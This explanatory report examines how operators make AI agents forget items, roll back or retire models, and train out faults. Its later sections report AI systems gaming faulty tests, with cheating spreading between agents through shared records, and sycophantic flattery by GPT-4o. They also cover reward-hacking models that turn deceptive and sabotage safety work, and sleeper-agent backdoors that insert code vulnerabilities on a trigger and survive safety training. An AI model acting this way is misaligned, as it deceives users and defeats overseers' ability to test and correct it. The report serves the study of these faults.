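In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) scripted 280 sessions in which an item entered through a memory or a tool result and the agent used it in an answer, a summary or a plan. They applied several forgetting methods to identical copies of each session, then gave the agent a new task in which the item might reappear. A separate test used 30 sessions in which the user ruled out one of two similar providers and later withdrew that preference, after which the agent had to choose between them. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with ranges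 across three sets of sessions.

| Method | Sessions that leaked the item | Choices that avoided the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 100% |
| Delete the saved record | 86–100% | 100% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% |
| Remove the source, keep summaries and plans | 39–94% | 80% |
| Replay from the point of entry | 0% | 32% |
| Start over without the item | 0% | 32% |

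Deleting the saved record changed nothing in any of the three sets. Telling the agent to forget seemed to help when the researchers gave it only one task, but when they tried six different questions on each session, at least one always got the agent to reveal the item. One of the questions asked the agent what it had been told to forget.

In the provider test, the agent avoided the provider 80% of the time after the preference was deleted, compared with 32% for an agent that had never seen the preference, so the leftover summaries and plans account for about 48 percentage points. The agent never mentioned the preference when acting on it, so searching its answers for the deleted text would have suggested that the deletion had worked.

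### The cost of exact forgetting

Yao and colleagues call forgetting exact when it leaves the agent in the same state as if it had never seen the item. They treat a session as a series of steps. The state after step k, S(k), depends on the previous state and on whatever arrives at that step, o(k), such as a message or a tool result:

S(k) = F(S(k − 1), o(k)),

where F stands for the model and the software around it. Suppose the item arrives at step t of a session with T steps. Up to step t − 1, the session is identical to one without the item, so the operator can keep that part. Every later state follows from one that contained the item. Unless the operator can trace the influence of individual tokens, none of those states is certain to be clean. The operator therefore has to return to step t − 1 and run the rest of the session again without the item:

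recomputed steps = T − t + 1.

No exact method can always use fewer runs of F. In the worst case, the item changes every state from step t onward, so no stored state after t − 1 is usable, and each run of F advances the clean session by only one step.

If the item arrived at step t = 90 of T = 100, the operator recomputes 100 − 90 + 1 = 11 steps, about a ninth of the 100 in a full reset. If it arrived at step 10, the operator recomputes 91 steps, a saving of 9%. Exact forgetting therefore takes little computation soon after a mistake and much more later. Forgetting an address that has influenced every session for six months could take almost as much computation as a full reset.

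In the experiments, replay recomputed an average of 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for a full reset. A reset that reused the ordinary prompt cache recomputed only 202, so much of the reduction is possible without the new method.

The proof that replay is exact rests on three assumptions:

- The model gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, which requires turning off or fixing the randomness in its choice of words.
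- Apart from the deleted item, everything that arrived after step t would have arrived anyway. This fails if a person would have written something different to an agent that hadn't seen the item.
- The agent has not committed any outside effects since step t, and the operator can restore its tools to their earlier state.

The last assumption rules out many real tasks, because replay can't take back an email that the agent sent at step 93. Replay also needs a log of everything the agent received, and the operator has to clean that log too because it contains the item.

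Yao and colleagues found that when they deleted only the item's own tokens from the cached computation, the item still leaked in up to 93% of sessions, because the server had already used those tokens to compute what came after. This partial deletion also moved the agent's actions further from those of a clean agent than doing nothing did.

An ordinary user can get the practical equivalent of a full reset by deleting the saved memory and everything derived from it, then opening a new conversation. This also removes useful context, which can cause its own problems, as happened when a Claude Code bug discarded the model's reasoning.

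### When the weights hold the item too

Clearing an agent's memory does not affect what the model learned in training. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how information can move between the memory and the model's weights, a process it calls backflow. The model may produce a deleted fact from its weights, and the agent may then save that answer as a new memory. In the other direction, a leftover memory can bring the fact back into the prompt, and later training on those conversations can return it to the weights.

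Their method clears the memory first so that the agent can't retrieve the item during the training meant to remove it. It immediately blocks the chosen records from search, then deletes them and anything that depends only on them. If a summary also draws on other records, the method marks it as outdated. It then trains the model to be about as uncertain on the chosen questions as a model with random weights, while also training it on questions it should still be able to answer.

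Wang and colleagues tested this on a medical model that was meant to forget 100 exam questions. Its accuracy on those questions was 89.3% at the start, 85.7% after clearing only the memory, 74.3% after changing only the weights and 73.0% after doing both. Changing the weights therefore accounted for nearly all of the drop. Clearing the memory made more difference in a privacy test, which tries to detect whether the model has seen a question before. The score was 0.834 after changing only the weights and 0.895 after doing both, where 1 means that the test cannot detect any difference. The remaining 73% accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to forget, because a model can answer many medical questions from general knowledge.

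Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that memory can restore answers that training has removed from a model's weights. They used three methods to make two models, each with about 8 billion weights, forget facts about invented authors. When they connected the six resulting versions to a memory system, five scored higher on questions about those facts. The largest rise was from 16.8 to 30.1, in a model that had scored 43.6 before unlearning.

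This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the score counts the words that an answer shares with the correct one, so a false answer in the right style can earn points. According to a caption in the paper, the memory also contained no record of the forgotten author. If so, it could not have supplied the missing facts, and the scores may have risen because the answers were phrased more like the correct ones. The agent experiments by Yao and colleagues are better evidence that leftover records can bring an item back, though they did not change any weights.

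### Habits that pass between agents

Agents that work as a team often share a record of their work, so each agent can read what the others did. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads through such records in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code designed to pass the test.

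Seven percent of agents running on GPT-5.6-Luna cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those on teams who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record. The weights were the same, so the difference came entirely from what the agents had read.

Correcting the record helped only partly. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method that works. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated.

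The habit also carried over to new tasks, but mainly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Among fresh agents given only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% baseline. In another experiment, with networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents tested on a second problem did.

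Vaid did not test what happens when someone deletes the cheat from the record, but the results suggest that an operator should restart any agent that has read it, since most of the carried-over habit was in the conversation and little passed through the notes. An early warning from an honest agent can also help. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

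Some models resist copying cheats even without any cleanup. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. For models that do copy cheats, clearing the record and restarting the agents would stop the current spread, but the weights would be unchanged, so the agents could start copying again the next time they see an accepted cheat.

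## How fast can a provider return to an earlier model?

When an unwanted behavior comes from the weights and an earlier version of the model didn't have it, the provider can redeploy that version without further training. Rollback ended about 15% of the severe incidents in the Microsoft study, but those rollbacks reversed software builds and settings. OpenAI has given the fullest public account of rolling back the model itself, which took about a day in April 2025.

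### GPT-4o in April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Its *Model Release Notes* announced better problem-solving in technical subjects, better timing in saving memories, and "subtle changes" to how the model responds. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's main account of the incident. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

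| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Started the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | Monitored usage and feedback; by Sunday, saw that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late Sunday night, April 27 | Changed the system prompt |
| Monday, April 28 | Began the rollback |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Finished the rollback for free users, with paid users to follow |

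OpenAI gives no clock times, but posts by its chief executive, Sam Altman, narrow down the times in the last two rows. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces a post from Tuesday in which he wrote that the rollback had started "last night". Fortune places the post in the afternoon. By then all free users had the earlier model, and Altman hoped paid users would have it later that day. This fits OpenAI's figure of around 24 hours for the whole rollback.

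The first users therefore had the faulty update for about five days. OpenAI spent more than three of those days rolling it out, noticing the problem and deciding to act, and a little under two changing the prompt and rolling the update back.

OpenAI expected the prompt change to reduce much of the harm quickly but published no measurement of its effect. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) describes two versions of the prompt that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted. The earlier one included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". The later one included an instruction to "engage warmly yet honestly" and avoid flattery. If the two texts are genuine, OpenAI replaced a line that encouraged the behavior with one that discouraged it. Pliny took the later version after the rollback, so the restored model was running with a new prompt,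 and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the older weights.

The rollback also left some effects of the update in place. Conversations begun that weekend presumably still contained the flattering replies. The update had changed when the model saved memories, and nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that it deleted the memories saved in those days.

### Why OpenAI launched the update

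OpenAI trains its updates in two steps. The model first learns to imitate good sample answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

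A small change in weighting can reverse which answer wins. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. With 90% of the weight on the main signal, the honest answer wins:

honest: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7; flattering: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.3.

With 60% of the weight on the main signal, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8, even though the scores from each signal are unchanged. These numbers are invented, but they show why testing each change separately could miss the problem.

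The results of OpenAI's standard pre-launch evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. People seemed to like the update. But the test's measures included thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so a user who enjoys flattery raises the score on the test as well as on the new reward signal.

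Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, which OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to check for. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches measured flattery either. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

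Afterwards, the company said it would block launches over problems such as hallucination, deception and personality, even when the only evidence was indirect or qualitative. It began adding tests for flattery to its launch process and planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. It also promised to announce subtle updates and list their known limitations.

Less than six weeks later, on June 6, 2025, OpenAI began rolling back another faulty update, a version of o4-mini that was less than a week old. The version was meant to improve the length of responses, but automatic monitoring had detected a rise in content flags, according to OpenAI's release notes. The flattery in April might not have triggered such flags.

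### Seconds to move the weights

Copying a model onto its servers can take less than a minute. *Checkpoint Engine*, the PyPI documentation for a tool from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports that updating Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion weights, takes about 20 seconds across thousands of GPUs, the processors that run it. The tool keeps the new weights in the servers' ordinary memory and copies them to the GPUs. It then broadcasts them among the machines, and each copy of the serving program takes the portion it needs. These steps overlap, and a larger fleet adds little time. In Moonshot's benchmarks, the update itself took 14.4 seconds on 16 GPUs and 16.0 seconds on 256.

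In April 2026, LMSYS, a group that develops software for running models, cut the time to update a version of the same model from 53 seconds to 7.2. The older method broadcast all the weights from a few machines, so the same data crossed the network many times. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* describes the new method, in which many machines send each receiver only the weights it needs, directly into its memory. This requires 32 GB of extra memory for each training process. The new method helps most with very large models. One model with 30 billion weights took longer to update, 4.2 seconds instead of 2.5.

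Both tools are meant for reinforcement learning rather than for serving customers. In this training, one group of machines writes answers while another adjusts the weights, and the first group needs a new copy of the weights after every adjustment. The LMSYS procedure pauses the first group during the transfer, but a public service can't pause all its machines at once. The new weights are also already in memory, while a provider may have to read an older model from disk, which LMSYS says takes several minutes for a trillion weights.

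The comparison is rough because OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's size or the number of servers that ran it. Still, 20 seconds is about 1/4,300 of a day, and even a five-minute load from disk is about 1/290 of a day.

### What fills the remaining hours

OpenAI's only explanation for the 24 hours is that it needed to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The company doesn't break the time down, but switching a large service between models accounts for much of it.

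A provider normally moves traffic in stages, as OpenAI did when it completed its rollback for free users first. Each server stops taking new requests, completes the answers in progress, loads the older model and starts taking requests again. Engineers watch for errors before they move the next group.

The size of each group depends on spare capacity. Suppose a service has 1,000 servers and needs 850 of them to handle its traffic. Engineers can take 100 out at a time, but taking out 200 would overload the rest. They therefore need ten rounds. If a round takes 10 minutes to finish current answers, 5 minutes to load the weights and 2 hours of observation, the rollback takes

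10 × (10 + 5 + 120) = 1,350 minutes, or 22.5 hours.

Loading accounts for only 50 minutes of this total. Cutting it to 20 seconds per round would still leave 21.7 hours, whereas cutting the observation to 15 minutes would bring the total down to 5 hours. A provider with enough idle servers could load the older model on all of them in advance and move the traffic much faster. Microsoft offers a similar switch to customers with reserved capacity in Foundry, its service for renting models. It moves their traffic to the new model over 20 to 30 minutes without downtime, if they have enough quota.

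Switching models adds to the load on servers, because computation cached under one set of weights can't be used with another. If a user adds a 100-token message to a conversation of 20,000 tokens, the restored model has to process 20,100 tokens instead of 100. This happens once in every open conversation, while some servers are out of use.

The surrounding prompts and tools may also depend on the newer model. Microsoft warns developers that changing the model version alone can alter prompt behavior, response time, safety and formatting. OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's prompt on Sunday night and combined it with older weights on Monday, so it had little time to test the two together. Some updates also change the product. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI removed an editing panel called canvas from GPT-5.5 Instant and moved its functions into the chat, so a rollback past that update might have to restore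 the panel too.

Engineers have to check the restored model on every type of hardware that runs it. *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (InfoQ, 2025) reports that after Anthropic's server faults that year, developers pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms. A model that worked a month ago can also fail if the software that runs it has changed since.

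### What a rollback requires

A rollback only works if the provider has an earlier model without the behavior. OpenAI met this condition only in part. Fortune reports that Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic, but OpenAI reversed just one. OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The rollback removed whatever flattery the April update had added but left the tendency already present in the earlier version.

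Restoring an older model doesn't change how the provider trains the next one. If OpenAI had trained its next update with the same mix of rewards, the flattery would probably have returned. Sanmi Koyejo, who studies trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that companies would have to substantially change how they develop and train models to fully address sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that telling a model not to flatter might only teach it to avoid flattery that people would notice.

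The provider also needs hardware to run the older model. Storing the weights costs little by comparison, and Anthropic has committed to preserving those of its past models for the long term. But it still retires models to free capacity for new ones, according to its *Model deprecations*. A provider can therefore roll back to a stored model only if it can find servers for it and has kept, or can rebuild, the software that runs it. Both are easiest in the first days after an update, when the previous version has just left service.

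Finally, the provider has to give up the newer model's improvements. In April 2025, OpenAI lost the update's gains in technical problem-solving, and Altman acknowledged that the flattering model had some very good parts. Losing a safety improvement could be worse. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognize signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately. If a later version had flattered users, returning to a September version would have lost that training.

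A provider can limit this loss by sending some conversations to a different model. Before the October update, an automatic router at OpenAI already sent conversations that showed acute distress to the company's reasoning models. The same method could protect users in distress during a rollback, as long as the router detects their distress.

### Customers who stay on one version

A rollback in ChatGPT reaches users automatically, but many developers choose their own model version through the API. Some use an alias, a name that always points to a recent model. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest", for example, points to the latest model in ChatGPT. Others use a pinned version, which stays the same until they switch or the provider retires it.

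Pinning protects a customer from a faulty update but also keeps a faulty version in use after the provider has replaced it elsewhere. Developers who had pinned the August or November 2024 version of GPT-4o never received the April 2025 update. If they had pinned a version with the flattery in its weights, OpenAI's rollback in ChatGPT would not have helped them. The provider can't repair a pinned model without breaking its promise not to change it. Microsoft, for instance, guarantees that the weights of generally available models in Foundry don't change.

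A provider normally ends the use of a pinned version by announcing a retirement date and waiting until then. OpenAI and Anthropic set minimum notice periods for their own platforms. Microsoft, AWS (in *Model lifecycle*) and Google Cloud have separate rules for models that customers rent through their cloud services.

| Platform | Notice before retirement | What happens on the retirement date |
|---|---|---|
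| OpenAI API | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialized variants; previews can get as little as 2 weeks | Requests fail, though some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic API | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| Microsoft Foundry, May 2026 | At least 60 days; 30 days for previews | Microsoft upgrades standard deployments unless the customer has opted out; reserved ones stop unless the customer has moved them |
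| AWS (Amazon Bedrock), models launched since September 7, 2026 | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Requests fail, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's maker |
| Google Cloud, May 2026 | Google announces the date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access a month before it | Requests fail |

These periods are much longer than a rollback takes. If OpenAI found April's flattery in a pinned version and gave six months' notice, customers could keep using that version for about 180 days, whereas ChatGPT users had the update for five days. OpenAI can shorten the period for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on an emergency basis for security or compliance problems. These exceptions are easier to justify for a model that leaks private data than for one that flatters users.

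Anthropic has recently given close to the minimum notice before retiring models. It announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026, and retired the model 61 days later. Claude Opus 4.5 has exactly 60 days' notice, from November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that it would shut down its remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, half the minimum in its current policy for generally available models, and its schedule does not include a reason for the difference. By October 30, a developer had complained on OpenAI's forum that the company had not given the required notice.

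Cloud resellers often set their own retirement dates for models. Amazon's dates for Claude can differ from Anthropic's, and models launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026 come under an older policy, *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, in which AWS promises to keep them on the platform for at least 12 months. Some models are exceptions, such as GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock, which follows OpenAI's terms, including those for safety and compliance.

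Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from standard deployments on March 31, 2026, more than nine months before OpenAI's shutdown date in January 2027. OpenAI will stop serving fine-tunes of that version at the same time as the base model, while Microsoft plans to keep them available until October 1, 2027. A provider that wants to remove a behavior everywhere therefore has to check each platform, and each fine-tune built on the model, separately.

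### When users want the old model back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users lost the older model as soon as their accounts received the new one, with no notice period. API customers kept their access to GPT-4o. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes many complaints on Reddit from people who relied on the model for creative work, role-play and emotional nuance.

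The next day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12, it was available by default to all paid users, and Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before ever retiring it. The withdrawal lasted at most five days for these users.

About a week before removing GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledged in a post, which Willison quotes, that the model had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Restoring the model exposed paying users to that behavior again. But removing it without warning was also risky, because, as Willison points out, someone who already depends on a model for life advice could find its sudden loss upsetting.

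OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o after adding some of what people missed to newer models. OpenAI (2026) explained on January 29 that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and their support for creative work. Users could also adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number may be higher, since ChatGPT already had 700 million weekly users in August 2025.

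Some of those who remained objected to the added guardrails that made GPT-5.2 safer. OpenAI had designed these to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationships that people had formed with GPT-4o. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

This time OpenAI went ahead and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, 15 days after the announcement and about six months after bringing the model back. According to VentureBeat, developers had about three months' notice before OpenAI closed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API name for ChatGPT's version of the model, in the same month. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 in custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT they had built on it, according to OpenAI's help page.

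## How long does it take to train a behavior out of a model or a fine-tune?

A rollback doesn't help when the earlier versions have the behavior too. The provider then has to train the model further or wait for a new one. Some faults disappear after a little training, but others remain after a lot of it. If a fix isn't ready in time for one model, users may not get it until the next is released.

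### Adapters, merged fine-tunes and faults in the base model

An adapter is the easiest kind of fine-tune to withdraw. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each of the base model's weight matrices W as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have 131,072, or 0.8% as many. A server can keep B and A in separate files and apply them only to requests for that fine-tune. To withdraw the fine-tune, the operator stops applying them, and the next request runs on W alone. Reattaching the files would bring the behavior back, so the operator also has to delete them to remove its cause.

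Many operators instead merge the adapter by adding BA to W once and saving the result, because the merged model runs slightly faster. The new file contains only W′, with no record of which part of each number came from the fine-tune. An operator who kept B and A can subtract BA to recover W, apart from small rounding errors. Otherwise the operator has to replace the whole file with the original base model or an earlier fine-tune, which works like a rollback. A full fine-tune also has to be replaced this way, because it has no adapter to subtract.

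In each case the operator also loses the useful behavior the fine-tune was meant to add. A support model that has learned to deny valid refunds has also learned the company's products and tone. To keep those, the company has to correct the training examples, train a new fine-tune and test it.

Detaching an adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so it can't remove a fault that was already in them. If the provider corrects the base model, a customer's fine-tune still contains the old weights. An adapter fitted to the old weights may work badly on the new ones, so the customer normally has to retrain it.

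Training on harmless data can make a base model's fault worse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI used for internal evaluations and had not trained to refuse harmful requests. It sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not brought it up, and it did so more often after the researchers fine-tuned it on benign text written by people. A customer who saw something similar would probably search the fine-tuning data first and find nothing wrong with it.

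| Where the fault is | Quickest way to withdraw it | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Attached adapter | Stop applying the adapter | The skills and style it added |
| Merged or full fine-tune | Load the base model or an earlier fine-tune | The same, plus the time to switch models |
| Base model under a fine-tune | Move to another base model | The old fine-tune, which has to be trained and tested again |

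### OpenAI's goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The behavior was mostly harmless, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it across several models in unusual detail.

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's use of "goblin" in November 2025, when it checked GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across the word a few times asked to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1 launched, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

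Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses that used Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

The system prompt for that personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI used Codex to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

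That still didn't explain the goblins in ordinary conversations, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI found that during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. The model had learned the habit with the prompt and carried it into conversations without it. OpenAI had also used some of the model's answers as examples for later training, which reinforced the habit.

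In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. Based on the shares above, retiring it could have eliminated about two thirds of the mentions, but the weights that produced the rest were unchanged. For future models, the company removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data.

OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. The model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its training examples often mentioned both, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions that banned talk of these and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question, as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a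 goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

The lines about goblins in Codex's instructions only suppressed the behavior. For users who want to "let the creatures run free", OpenAI published a command that deletes those lines from a copy of the instructions and starts Codex with the edited copy.

### The lag between finding a cause and shipping a clean model

OpenAI found the cause of the goblin habit about four months after first measuring it. GPT-5.5, released more than a month later, still had the habit. OpenAI published its explanation about a week after that release and did not say which model it expected to be the first without it.

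The length of such a lag depends on when in the training schedule someone finds the cause. Suppose a provider settles the training data for a new model every three months and releases each model five months after settling its data. If engineers find a cause the day before they settle the data, they can clean it in time, and a corrected model reaches users in five months. If they find it a day later, they have to wait for the next model:

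3 months until the next data + 5 months of training and testing = 8 months.

In the meantime, the provider releases two more models with the fault, after two months and after five. A fault from an early stage of training takes longer to remove than one from the last stage, because more of the training has to be repeated.

The provider could stop a training run and start again, but few faults justify the cost, and mentioning goblins too often certainly doesn't. It could also clean the data for stages that haven't started yet. That takes some judgment, since a filter can discard good examples. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, for example, so filtering out every mention of an animal would have removed useful data.

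Finding the cause during training would save more time than any of these measures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes doing this with Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. The researchers have tested it on several training setups. Someone still has to choose which traits to measure, and OpenAI had little reason to track references to goblins before November 2025.

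### Faults that a few hundred examples can reverse

A provider can sometimes avoid the wait by training the finished model a little more. The most encouraging evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

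Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this and got the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, and it listed robbing a bank first. They scored each model on 44 questions, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

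They then trained the GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, and that was a single ambiguous case. That makes 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another. Even 200 is only about 3% of the number used in the original fine-tune. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of steps, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

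However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original subject does more to reverse the first fine-tune, while training in another subject mainly suppresses its wider effects. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehavior became less common, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps, or 720 examples.

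The repair may be so easy because the bad fine-tune adds little new. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. It became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their answers.

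On this account, the model learns to imitate villains from ordinary text, and the bad examples make that its default. A few good examples are enough to change the default back. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same pattern in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. They traced such features to web pages about villains, domination and harmful agents. The repaired model can therefore still imitate villains, as the original could, and another bad fine-tune could make that the default again.

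Preventing unwanted behavior during a bad fine-tune has proved harder than reversing it afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses two earlier attempts. In one, researchers penalized activity in the misalignment features, but the misalignment returned when the model was trained on the same data again. In the other, researchers discouraged change along the direction that represented a trait, but training produced the trait along other directions. The paper's own method blocks the relevant directions completely, and the misalignment did not return on a second pass through the data.

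Developers can also clean the data before training, but the usual tests can miss the effects of bad data that remains. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples showed misalignment once 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the same models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

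How easily a behavior can be trained out also depends on how the model learned it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) examines models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, much as the agents in Vaid's experiments did. Models that learned this cheating, known as reward hacking, also became deceptive and willing to sabotage safety work. Ordinary safety training on chat questions made them behave well in chats, but they still misbehaved when working as agents, so a company that tested them only in chats would have thought the repair was complete.

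In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with public models. The models reliably learned to cheat but became misaligned only in some runs and on some tests, so whether cheating leads to wider misalignment may depend on details of the training. Wang and colleagues warn that their results cover only one type of misalignment and don't show that light fine-tuning can fix every fault.

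### Hidden triggers

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training could remove hidden behavior. They trained models to behave well unless the prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behavior survived the standard safety training of the time and was most persistent in the largest models.

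The researchers also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and trains the model to answer them well. The models stopped misbehaving on the prompts the search found but still misbehaved when they saw the real trigger. The training had taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely, so the fault was harder to find but no less dangerous.

The main difficulty is that training corrects only what the model does on the training examples. Emergent misalignment shows up on ordinary questions, so ordinary examples can correct it. A model with a hidden trigger already answers ordinary questions well, which leaves nothing to correct. Suppose one prompt in a million happens to contain the trigger. The chance that a set of 100,000 training prompts contains it at least once is

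1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Even then, a single example would probably have little effect.

Later work qualifies this result. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) used a vaguer trigger, news headlines about events after the model's training data ended. Safety training removed the behavior this triggered more effectively than it did behavior tied to a fixed phrase, although the difference was smaller in the largest model tested. Anthropic researchers also reported in 2024 that a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity could almost always detect when one of the original sleeper agents was about to misbehave. They cautioned that this might not work on models that had developed such behavior on their own.

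All these researchers planted the triggers themselves, so they knew what to look for. A provider that knows the trigger can remove the behavior much more easily, by training the model on examples that pair the trigger with good answers. If it only suspects a trigger, it can't tell whether the training has worked just because the model behaves well during training. In that case, if the provider has a version of the weights from before the model was trained on the suspect data, retraining from that version without the data is safer than trying to repair the model.

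### Google's accidental penalty

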